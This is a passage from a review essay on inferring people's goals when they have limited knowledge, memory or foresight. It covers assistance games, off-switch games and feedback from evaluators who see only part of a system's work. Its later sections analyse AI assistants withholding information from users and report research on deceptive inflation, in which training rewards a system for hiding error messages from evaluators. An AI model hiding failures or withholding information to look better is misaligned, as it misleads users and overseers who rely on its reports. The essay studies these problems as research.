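Armstrong and Mindermann, crediting earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, explain that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference if the observer assumes errors are random. An assistant that made this mistake and believed in the $200 dislike would, on the agent's behalf, turn down any box holding less than $300, when the agent only needed the answer to a sum.

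An observer with a hidden-state model allows that the agent may refuse every time because it hasn't done the computation. The observer then learns no more from five refusals than from one, and rightly remains unsure whether the agent dislikes boxes.

### False beliefs

Someone walks across town to a noodle bar, finds it closed and eats at a café next door to their home. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed has to conclude that they wanted the walk. If the observer allows that the person may have thought it was open, the obvious explanation is that the person prefers noodles. The observer can infer this by assigning probabilities to pairs of a reward and a belief, instead of to rewards alone.

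*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) took this approach, inferring people's preferences together with their failings. Psychologists have used similar models, known as the Bayesian theory of mind, to describe how people understand each other. In these models, an observer treats other people as POMDP planners whose beliefs may be false. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews this work.

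The inconsistency in the 2015 title refers to preferences that change as a reward gets closer. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) adapts an example from Evans and colleagues. A person likes a vegan restaurant best, then doughnuts, then noodles. They set off for the vegan restaurant but pass a doughnut shop on the way, where they give in and later regret it. A standard observer would wrongly conclude that they like doughnuts best. The route can reveal the mistake if there was an identical doughnut shop nearer the start, because someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. In simulations, Çelikok and colleagues' AI infers biases like this one and steers people towards better decisions, for example by driving a slightly longer route that avoids the shop.

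Inverse rational control, which Xaq Pitkow, Paul Schrater and others developed from 2018, extends the idea to longer tasks. The observer assumes that the person solves a POMDP correctly, but that this POMDP may not match the real task. The person might overestimate how reliable their instruments are. For each combination of candidate reward and world model, the observer works out the best policy, tracks the beliefs that a person with that model would form along the way, and checks how well the policy predicts what the person did. This takes a lot of computation because every combination is a new POMDP to solve.

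The observer may be unable to deduce the person's false model from the limits on their thinking. *Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) shows why, using an agent that has to keep something steady, such as a landing drone, and is penalised for the precision of its beliefs. When the penalty is high enough, the agent does best to reason with a false model of how stable the world is. But different false models can work equally well. There are two best strategies when the agent controls one quantity, and infinitely many when it controls several. They range from mostly trusting its own predictions and moving smoothly to reacting to each new observation and moving frantically. An observer has to watch the agent's movements to find out which strategy it uses.

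These agents also move more than an agent with no penalty on computation would, to make up for their poor estimates. An observer who left out that penalty could mistake the extra movement for a stronger preference for being on target.

### Limited search

A person may know all the facts and still not plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models people who plan a little, act, then plan again. Its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the person acts, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, and it extends a plan only when it needs to predict the next one. An observer can therefore infer the goal of someone who backtracks or fails irreversibly. For example, someone who uses their only key on the wrong door may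 still want what is behind the other one.

This approach still includes some noise. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version, in which the person searches for a limited time and then chooses actions with the Boltzmann formula, based on the values the search produced. Most of the methods in this section include similar randomness. Without it, a single action that the model could not explain would reduce the probability of the person's true goal to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

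Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how long people search as well as what they want. In their model, person i runs a known search method for n steps and then acts. The number of steps is hidden and may change from one action to the next, so the observer averages over it:

P(a | s) = Σ_n P(n | η_i) × P(a | s, R, n)

Here η_i describes how long person i usually searches. The observer looks for the R and η_i that make the recorded actions most probable. Running the search separately for every n would take too long. Jacob and colleagues therefore use anytime algorithms, like the ones the delivery companies use in Larson and Sandholm's work, so a single run to the largest n also gives the answer for every smaller n.

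They give an example that the Boltzmann formula cannot handle. An agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when it can easily reach both. When finding the way to the orange star takes a harder search, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the path to the orange star hasn't become longer. The values of the two routes haven't changed, so a Boltzmann chooser would still prefer the orange star. An observer who knows how far the agent can search could help it by pointing out the first turn.

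### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested their model on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. It also recovered the search depths almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model inferred nearly the same β for all five agents.

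This is a favourable test, since Jacob and colleagues generated the data with their own model. The results are also less encouraging about inferring goals than about inferring limits. The researchers suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in the rewards the model inferred for the exits.

The second task used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three coloured patches and another has to pick it out. A literal speaker uses a word that fits the colour, while a more strategic speaker considers how the listener will interpret the word, and might call a purple patch "blue" if there is another purple one. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, their model identified the speaker's patch 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, their model was right 82.7% of the time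 and the Boltzmann version 83.5%. A purely literal model reached 83.3%, so neither kind of limit improved accuracy much.

In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of players' moves when it inferred a separate search budget for each range of player ratings. The comparison model, which predicted 43.8%, also searched, but varied how much the search relied on an initial assessment of each move; it was not a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so neither model had to infer the players' goals.

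The inferred budgets make sense. Stronger chess players seem to search for longer, as do players with more time or a stronger opponent, and the weakest players of the colour game seem to speak literally. These patterns are better evidence for the model than its accuracy is. But none of the three tests shows that allowing for limited search reveals people's goals more accurately.

### Forgetting

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) apply the same idea to memory. Their example is a person who looks for a misplaced phone in several unlikely places. The search seems irrational to someone who saw where the phone was, but it is sensible given what the searcher remembers.

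In their model, the agent can store its whole history, but the entries decay. Because the record can change, the agent has to go back over all of it at each step and compute its beliefs by Bayes's rule from what it now remembers. Wilson's agent, described earlier, differs in having too few memory states to hold everything.

The test takes place in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent has to go to whichever of the two ends at the top has the same object. At each step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, it has a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting for three steps, but a 62% chance of remembering at least one of four, so it learns to look at the object several times before leaving. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it skips the room and guesses. An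 observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the agent with θ = 0.7 liked the room and that the agent with θ = 1 didn't care which end it reached.

The observer infers θ using nested particle filtering. It considers many possible values of θ and, for each value, many possible memories the agent could have. After every action, it updates these memories, works out what an agent with each memory would believe, and gives more weight to the memories that would have led to the action. In simulations with 11 values of θ, the average error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Some values were hard to tell apart at first because agents with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 often act alike.

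Zhu and colleagues then trained an AI assistant that can see the goal but not the user's memory. It can either do nothing, remind the user of what they saw for a small penalty, or tell them what to do for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less, and to give more reminders and some direct advice at intermediate values. For users with θ of 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct advice, since they would forget a reminder at once.

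The users in these experiments were simulated agents that forgot exactly as the observer assumed. The observer also knew how the maze worked and what the user wanted. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that an assistant can measure a known kind of forgetting from behaviour, but they leave open whether it could infer the goal at the same time.

### Foresight and learning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) uses data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its model learns one reward and several planners. Each planner adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. The model then finds the mixture of planners that best fits people's behaviour in each situation. The table gives the share of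 actions that each model predicted correctly in situations it had not been trained on.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth of planning | 61% | 65% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation without learning a reward | 69% | 79% |

Letting planning depth vary clearly improved on the standard assumption of unlimited foresight. But a program that only copied people did better still, so predicting behaviour in familiar situations doesn't require inferring goals. Kim and colleagues also looked for links between planning depth and personality traits such as impulsiveness, but the correlations were modest and some were not statistically significant.

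People's limits may also change as we observe them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. It considers learners whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, and learners who gradually approach Boltzmann choice around the true values. For each kind, it proves that some inference methods have guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. In the box problem, an agent's choices are much better evidence of its tastes once it has learned to do the computation.

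### What the wrong model costs

The clearest measurement comes from *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), which simulated doctors testing patients for a disease that half the patients have. Each test subtracts 1 point from the doctor's score and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 36. The probability that a patient has the disease is 0.84 after two positive tests and 0.93 after three, and an unbiased doctor waits for the third test.

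Jarrett and colleagues gave two doctors different biases. One overestimates how informative the tests are, while the other interprets them correctly but settles for less evidence. Both tend to make a diagnosis after two positive tests. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that doctors have no such biases, estimated that a mistake was only 2.7 times as bad for the first doctor and 2.6 times as bad for the second, a difference well within the margin of error.

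The standard method therefore made both doctors seem less concerned about mistakes than they were, and could not distinguish them. A hospital that accepted its results might warn both about the harm of misdiagnosis, when the first needed accurate figures for the tests. Jarrett and colleagues' method distinguished the two biases, though it had the advantage of being given what the doctors valued.

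Using the wrong model of foresight may distort the inferred goals less than the predictions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rewards inferred by the standard method and by the method with variable foresight correlated at about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking. Training the same method twice on the same data gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.88, so changing the model of foresight made little further difference.

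This is only weak reassurance, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards and both methods could be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues also gave every planning depth equal weight while the program learned the reward, and let the depth vary with the situation only afterwards. The program therefore couldn't use what it learned about when people look further ahead to revise the reward it had learned.

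### Can behaviour separate goals from limits?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer a person's goals without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

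In the box problem, an agent that always takes the cash might be any of these:

- an agent that wants money, hasn't done the computation and takes what looks best;
- an agent that dislikes boxes, knows what is inside and takes what it likes best;
- an agent that wants to lose money, hasn't done the computation and takes what looks worst to it;
- an agent that wants nothing and takes cash by reflex.

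Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Describing the reflex takes little more than describing the behaviour. Every other explanation must also generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The agent that wants to lose money is the first agent with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple. These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation was short. They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the reflex, but present this as a conjecture.

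They apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine that has to act on the person's behalf. Whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. For example, if the person might either want the box or want equally strongly to avoid it, the machine can do no better than toss a coin. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can account for their behaviour there too.

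This result also applies to hidden-state models. A planner can include a belief state, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting covers POMDPs. Researchers who use these models get definite answers because they fix part of the explanation in advance. Jarrett and colleagues make this explicit in their framework, inverse decision modelling, which requires the observer to state which parts are fixed and which are inferred.

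| Method | What the observer assumes | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann errors | Random errors around the true values | Goal |
| Inverse rational control | Sound reasoning from the person's own model of the world | Goal and that model |
| Jacob and colleagues | The search method | Goal and length of search |
| Jarrett and colleagues, medical example | The value of each outcome | Biases in belief and choice |
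| Zhu and colleagues | Goal and type of forgetting | Rate of forgetting and current beliefs |

The hidden-state assumption, that people choose well given what they believe, rules out the reflex and the wish to lose money as explanations, but it still allows different combinations of belief and taste. Suppose the agent believes the box is full with probability q and has a dislike of boxes equivalent to losing d dollars. It takes the cash whenever 200q − d is less than 100. Taking the cash is therefore consistent with a belief of 0.4 and no dislike of boxes, or with certainty that the box is full and a dislike of $150.

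An observer can separate these by changing what the agent knows. If the agent takes the box after seeing proof that it is full, its dislike must be worth less than $100. Offering boxes with known chances of being full measures the dislike more exactly. An agent with no dislike will switch from cash to box at a probability of 0.5, and one with a dislike worth $20 will switch at 0.6.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that an observer can identify preferences more easily when decisions are more uncertain. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 10%. An observer can't infer this ratio from patients who are certainly ill or certainly healthy, because every sensible doctor would treat the first group and send the second home.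 But an observer who sees the doctor treat a patient with a 12% chance and send home one with an 8% chance can put the ratio between about 7 and 12. The paper proves that an observer can recover exact preferences in some cases even when the decision-maker isn't optimal.

A sceptic could still say that the proof changed the agent's tastes, so that it now likes boxes whose contents someone has proved. Asking the agent wouldn't rule this out, because Armstrong and Mindermann's framework treats its answer as more behaviour to explain. The hidden-state modeller has to assume that a proof changes what people believe but not what they want.

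The hidden-state view replaces one assumption with another, but the new one is usually easier to defend. An observer can often find out whether someone has seen a proof, had time to think or lacked a fact, but independent evidence that a person's errors are random is much harder to find. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions that researchers could identify and give to machines.

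If the fixed part is wrong, a hidden-state modeller can make the opposite mistake to the one in the box problem and read a preference as a belief. To study how doctors decide when to order a brain scan, Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They fixed the value of a confident diagnosis and the cost of a scan, then inferred how optimistic doctors were, meaning how far they overestimated what tests could tell them. Doctors seemed much less optimistic with women, patients over 75 and carriers of a genetic risk factor. But doctors may care more about reaching a diagnosis for some patients than for others. Because the method gives every diagnosis the same value, that difference in concern would appear in the results as a difference in optimism.

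## AI assistants whose users see or understand less

An AI assistant usually has to act while it is still learning what someone wants, and its actions can change what that person sees. Assistance games model both. In these games, a human and an assistant share a reward that only the human knows, so the assistant has to work out the human's goals while it helps. Early analyses assumed that both players could see everything else about the world.

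Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, dropped this assumption. Their partially observable assistance game is a POMDP with two players:

- The human and the assistant each choose an action at every step, and the next state depends on both.
- Each then receives their own observation, which depends on the new state and on what both players did.
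- Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where θ describes the human's tastes. Only the human observes θ.

A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward. Finding an optimal pair is probably much harder than solving an ordinary POMDP, because neither player knows what the other has seen.

The definition leaves open why the human misses something. The assistant may not have displayed a log, or may have displayed one too long to read. Emmons and colleagues point out that assistants already search the web and return only summaries, and that some models can process input as long as 16 novels. But they model users who reason badly as having correct beliefs and making Boltzmann errors. Their paper therefore contains both a hidden-state model and a noise model, which lead to different conclusions about whether an assistant should tell its user everything.

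### Withholding information from a rational user

In the paper's terms, an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense.

If the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. When an optimal pair does involve interference, the assistant can send the better signal instead. The human can then privately add noise to recreate the worse signal and act as before. This new pair earns the same reward, so it is also optimal. This is the earlier argument that free information never hurts, extended to two players with a shared goal.

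An assistant that knows something the user doesn't may have to hide some information to convey what it knows. In one example, a user lists the available versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each deletion alone destroys information, but a user who knows the policy can tell from the shorter list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in at least one optimal pair of assistant and user policies, the assistant never interferes with what the user observes, if interference means that its policy as a whole leaves the user with less information.

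The assistant also doesn't need to hide entries if it can send the user unlimited messages. Emmons and colleagues doubt this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and users may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also hide information to learn what the user wants. In one example, a user picks between two computers of the same kind, and the assistant must later choose between two different kinds for them. The later choice matters ten times as much. If the user picks the computer they like better, the assistant learns nothing about which kind they prefer. It does best to make one computer look like the other kind and see what the user picks. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if the user could state their preferences.

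### The summary and the manual

With a Boltzmann-rational user, withholding information can be best even if the assistant has no private information and nothing to learn. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user must run a command with one of two settings. One setting is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the user a summary, which identifies the better setting, or a manual, which also gives its value. The user chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

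| What the user has read | Expected value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average of the two | 4 | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

A rational reader would get 4 from either document. The Boltzmann user does better with the summary, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

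The summary does better than the manual because a user who learns that the choice hardly matters picks the worse setting 27% of the time, even after reading which one is better. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as more complicated and therefore easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't depend on its length or difficulty.

Whether the summary is better also depends on β. At β = 0.1, the user averages 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, and the summary is better only when β is above about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that more information is at least as good when β is small enough, and less is better when β is large enough, provided that the extra detail never changes which option is best. (The second proposition is printed with the comparison reversed, but its proof gives this version.) So the most error-prone users should get the manual and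 the nearly rational ones the summary, which is the opposite of what information overload would suggest.

Whether the assistant should withhold the manual depends on why the user makes mistakes. In Flynn and Sastry's model, Boltzmann choice arises because choosing precisely takes effort, and a user who knows that little is at stake can make less effort. If we subtract the effort from the reward, the manual is worth 3.46 and the summary 3.33. The manual is also better if the apparent errors reflect tastes that the analyst can't see. Withholding it is better only if the errors are pure slips, which save the user no effort and happen more often when less is at stake.

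A hidden-state model of an overloaded reader would account for the manual's length. If reading the summary lowers the reward by 0.1 and reading the manual lowers it by 1, a reader who then chooses correctly gets 3.9 with the summary and 3 with the manual. The extra detail could still be worth reading if it affected the decision. For example, if a third setting were worth exactly 2, the manual would raise the average reward before the reading penalty from 4 to 4.5, because the reader would switch to the third setting whenever the better of the other two was worth only 1.

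Even then, the assistant has no reason to hide the manual from readers who can judge whether to open it, because it can show them the summary first and leave the manual available. The example is therefore mostly an artefact of the noise model and gives little support for withholding information from people who are short of time.

In a simulation from the same paper, the assistant should hide more products from users who choose more randomly. Each of five products is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees only the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for two of them, and can only hide products. A user who chooses almost at random averages 1.00 when shown all five, but about 1.21 when shown only the product the assistant expects to be best. A user who always picks the highest visible number averages 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with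 one product hidden and 1.21 with four hidden. Without the assistant's private information, hiding products only lowers the reward.

### Asking for approval

In the original off-switch game, which Wängberg and colleagues also analysed, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the state. They list faster computation and extra sensors among the reasons an AI might observe more than a human.

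The main example fits that reading. A user wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and it checks the code to find out which. A user with enough time could presumably do the same check, so the user's missing observation can stand for a missing computation. The four combinations of operating system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

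| User's system | Running code for 1.0 | Running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval, the user must decide based only on their own version number. They refuse on 1.0, where running the code gives an average reward of −1, and agree on 2.0, where it gives 2. The average reward over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best policies, the assistant asks only about code for 2.0 and runs code for 1.0 without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals. This raises the average reward to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

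Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the user's, and that never asking is optimal if the user's observations add nothing to the assistant's. Between these extremes, telling the user more can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant should ask every time if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, for an average reward of 1. If the user sees the full number, the assistant should ask about only one of two kinds of code, and the average reward rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few messages can also make it ask less, but always asking is optimal again if it can pass on everything it has seen.

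In the main example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from a request for approval that the code is for version 2.0. Garber and colleagues also study users who miss such inferences and judge the action only by their own observations. These users are boundedly rational but make no random errors.

More information can harm these users. Suppose an assistant knows whether a software update is sound or faulty, and the six cases below are equally likely.

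| Type of computer | Installing a sound update | Installing a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 2 | −3 |
| Desktop | 2 | 0 |
| Server | −6 | 0 |

The assistant rejects faulty updates itself and asks the user only about sound ones. A user who knows only whether the computer is a server accepts the update on laptops and desktops, because updates there are worth 0.25 on average, and refuses it on servers. The average reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the user also learns that the computer is a laptop, they refuse, because updates on laptops are worth −0.5 on average and the user has forgotten that the assistant would not have asked about a faulty one. The overall average reward then falls to 0.33.

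Withholding information can therefore help even without Boltzmann noise. But the fault here is in how the user updates their beliefs, which most hidden-state models assume people do perfectly. The assistant could also fix it by saying that the update is sound, if it could send that message and the user took it into account.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead treat limited thinking as noise. The human first sends the robot some choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer, and the robot estimates the human's tastes from these. The robot then considers a new option and either goes ahead with it, does nothing or lets the human decide. The human's type consists of their tastes and their random errors, which represent limits such as a lack of time.

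For example, the usual recipe might be worth 0, while the robot estimates that a new one is worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Going ahead with the new recipe is worth 1, and deferring to a human who makes no errors is worth 1.08. If the human's valuation of each recipe has an error with a standard deviation of 1, deferring is worth only 0.91, so the robot goes ahead. But if the standard deviation of the robot's estimate is 2, deferring to the same human is worth 1.26.

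A robot that is certain of the recipes' values never gains by deferring to such a human, because the human can only add errors. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that track their own uncertainty.

But that uncertainty can be about facts rather than tastes. In the file-deletion game, the assistant knows exactly how much the user values each outcome, yet it still asks about code for 2.0 because it doesn't know which system the user has. A model in which the human contributes only tastes and errors leaves out this reason to defer.

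### Feedback based on appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback when the evaluators can't see everything and the developers ignore this. An evaluator compares two runs of a system, sees observations o and o′, and prefers the first run with probability

P(o ≻ o′) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

G is the true value of a run, and the expectations are over the evaluator's beliefs about what happened. Lang and colleagues expect evaluators to miss things partly because checking all of a system's work takes too long. Missing observations can therefore represent a lack of time, and Boltzmann noise models the evaluator's other mistakes.

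The noise does little harm in this model. With enough comparisons, developers can measure each probability and calculate the difference in expected value from it. If evaluators see everything, this recovers G up to a constant. Hidden information is the main problem, because the standard method treats what evaluators believe about a run as the truth and so trains the system to produce runs that look good.

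In one example, a system can try to install some software. The attempt succeeds half the time, and is worth 6 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. The system can also hide any error messages, which lowers the value of either outcome by 1. Installing openly is therefore worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. Evaluators take a success message at face value and score it 6. When the log is empty, they think there is a 10% chance that the system hid a failure, worth −5, and a 90% chance that it did nothing, worth 0, so they score the run −0.5. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (6 − 0.5)/2 = 2.75 on average, compared with 1 for installing openly, and training favours it. Installing openly would look better only if evaluators thought an empty log had more than an 80% chance of hiding a failure.

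Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system makes people overestimate it more than the best policy would, so it looks better. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value so that people don't underestimate it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when events fully determine what evaluators observe, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

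There is some evidence that this happens with real people. According to Lang and Forré, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models misled evaluators with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs.

Developers can train better policies if they know what evaluators believe. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluators' beliefs into account found it three times, once by luck. It failed in the fourth test because a successful installation looked the same to evaluators whether or not the system had arranged to hide errors. Their feedback gave only an average value for the two cases, so the developers couldn't tell how much the evaluators disliked hidden errors.

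### Code that an evaluator reads but doesn't understand

Lang and colleagues hope that developers will let evaluators see everything, but this won't help evaluators who can't understand what they see. Someone checking an attempted proof, for instance, may have every line in front of them and still not know whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat not seeing enough and not understanding what one sees as separate problems.

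They describe each piece of AI behaviour by its features, such as whether some code is valid or has a security flaw. Its true value is

G = Σ_ω λ(ω)R(ω)

where λ(ω) is how strongly feature ω is present and R(ω) is how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator's score uses the same values R but replaces λ with ε, the features they believe are present. Missing data and missing understanding both make ε differ from λ, so one formula covers both. This is the clearest use of the hidden-state idea in these papers, and unlike a belief state, it doesn't require the evaluator to have a probability for every possible course of events.

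In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code, only one of which has a security flaw, and doesn't notice the flaw. Their scores then contain no information about how much they dislike security flaws, so a system that valued flaws would fit the feedback as well as one that avoided them.

Adding a fifth piece of code can solve this. It has the same features as the first, including the flaw, but the evaluator notices the flaw in this one. If they score the first piece 2 and the fifth −8, the flaw must lower their score by 10. The developers can conclude that the first piece also deserved −8, even though the evaluator still thinks it is fine.

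This works only if the developers know which of the two flaws the evaluator noticed. If they wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed both, no set of values would fit the two scores, because pieces with the same features should get the same score. If the evaluator had missed both flaws and the developers assumed otherwise, they would infer that the evaluator didn't mind security flaws. The observer in the box problem makes the same mistake by treating a missed computation as a preference.

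Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if the feedback still leaves only one possible answer about the evaluator's values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since researchers have found ways to translate these into concepts people understand. They have not tested the proposal. Its success would depend on whether those representations capture what evaluators fail to notice as well as what is in the code.
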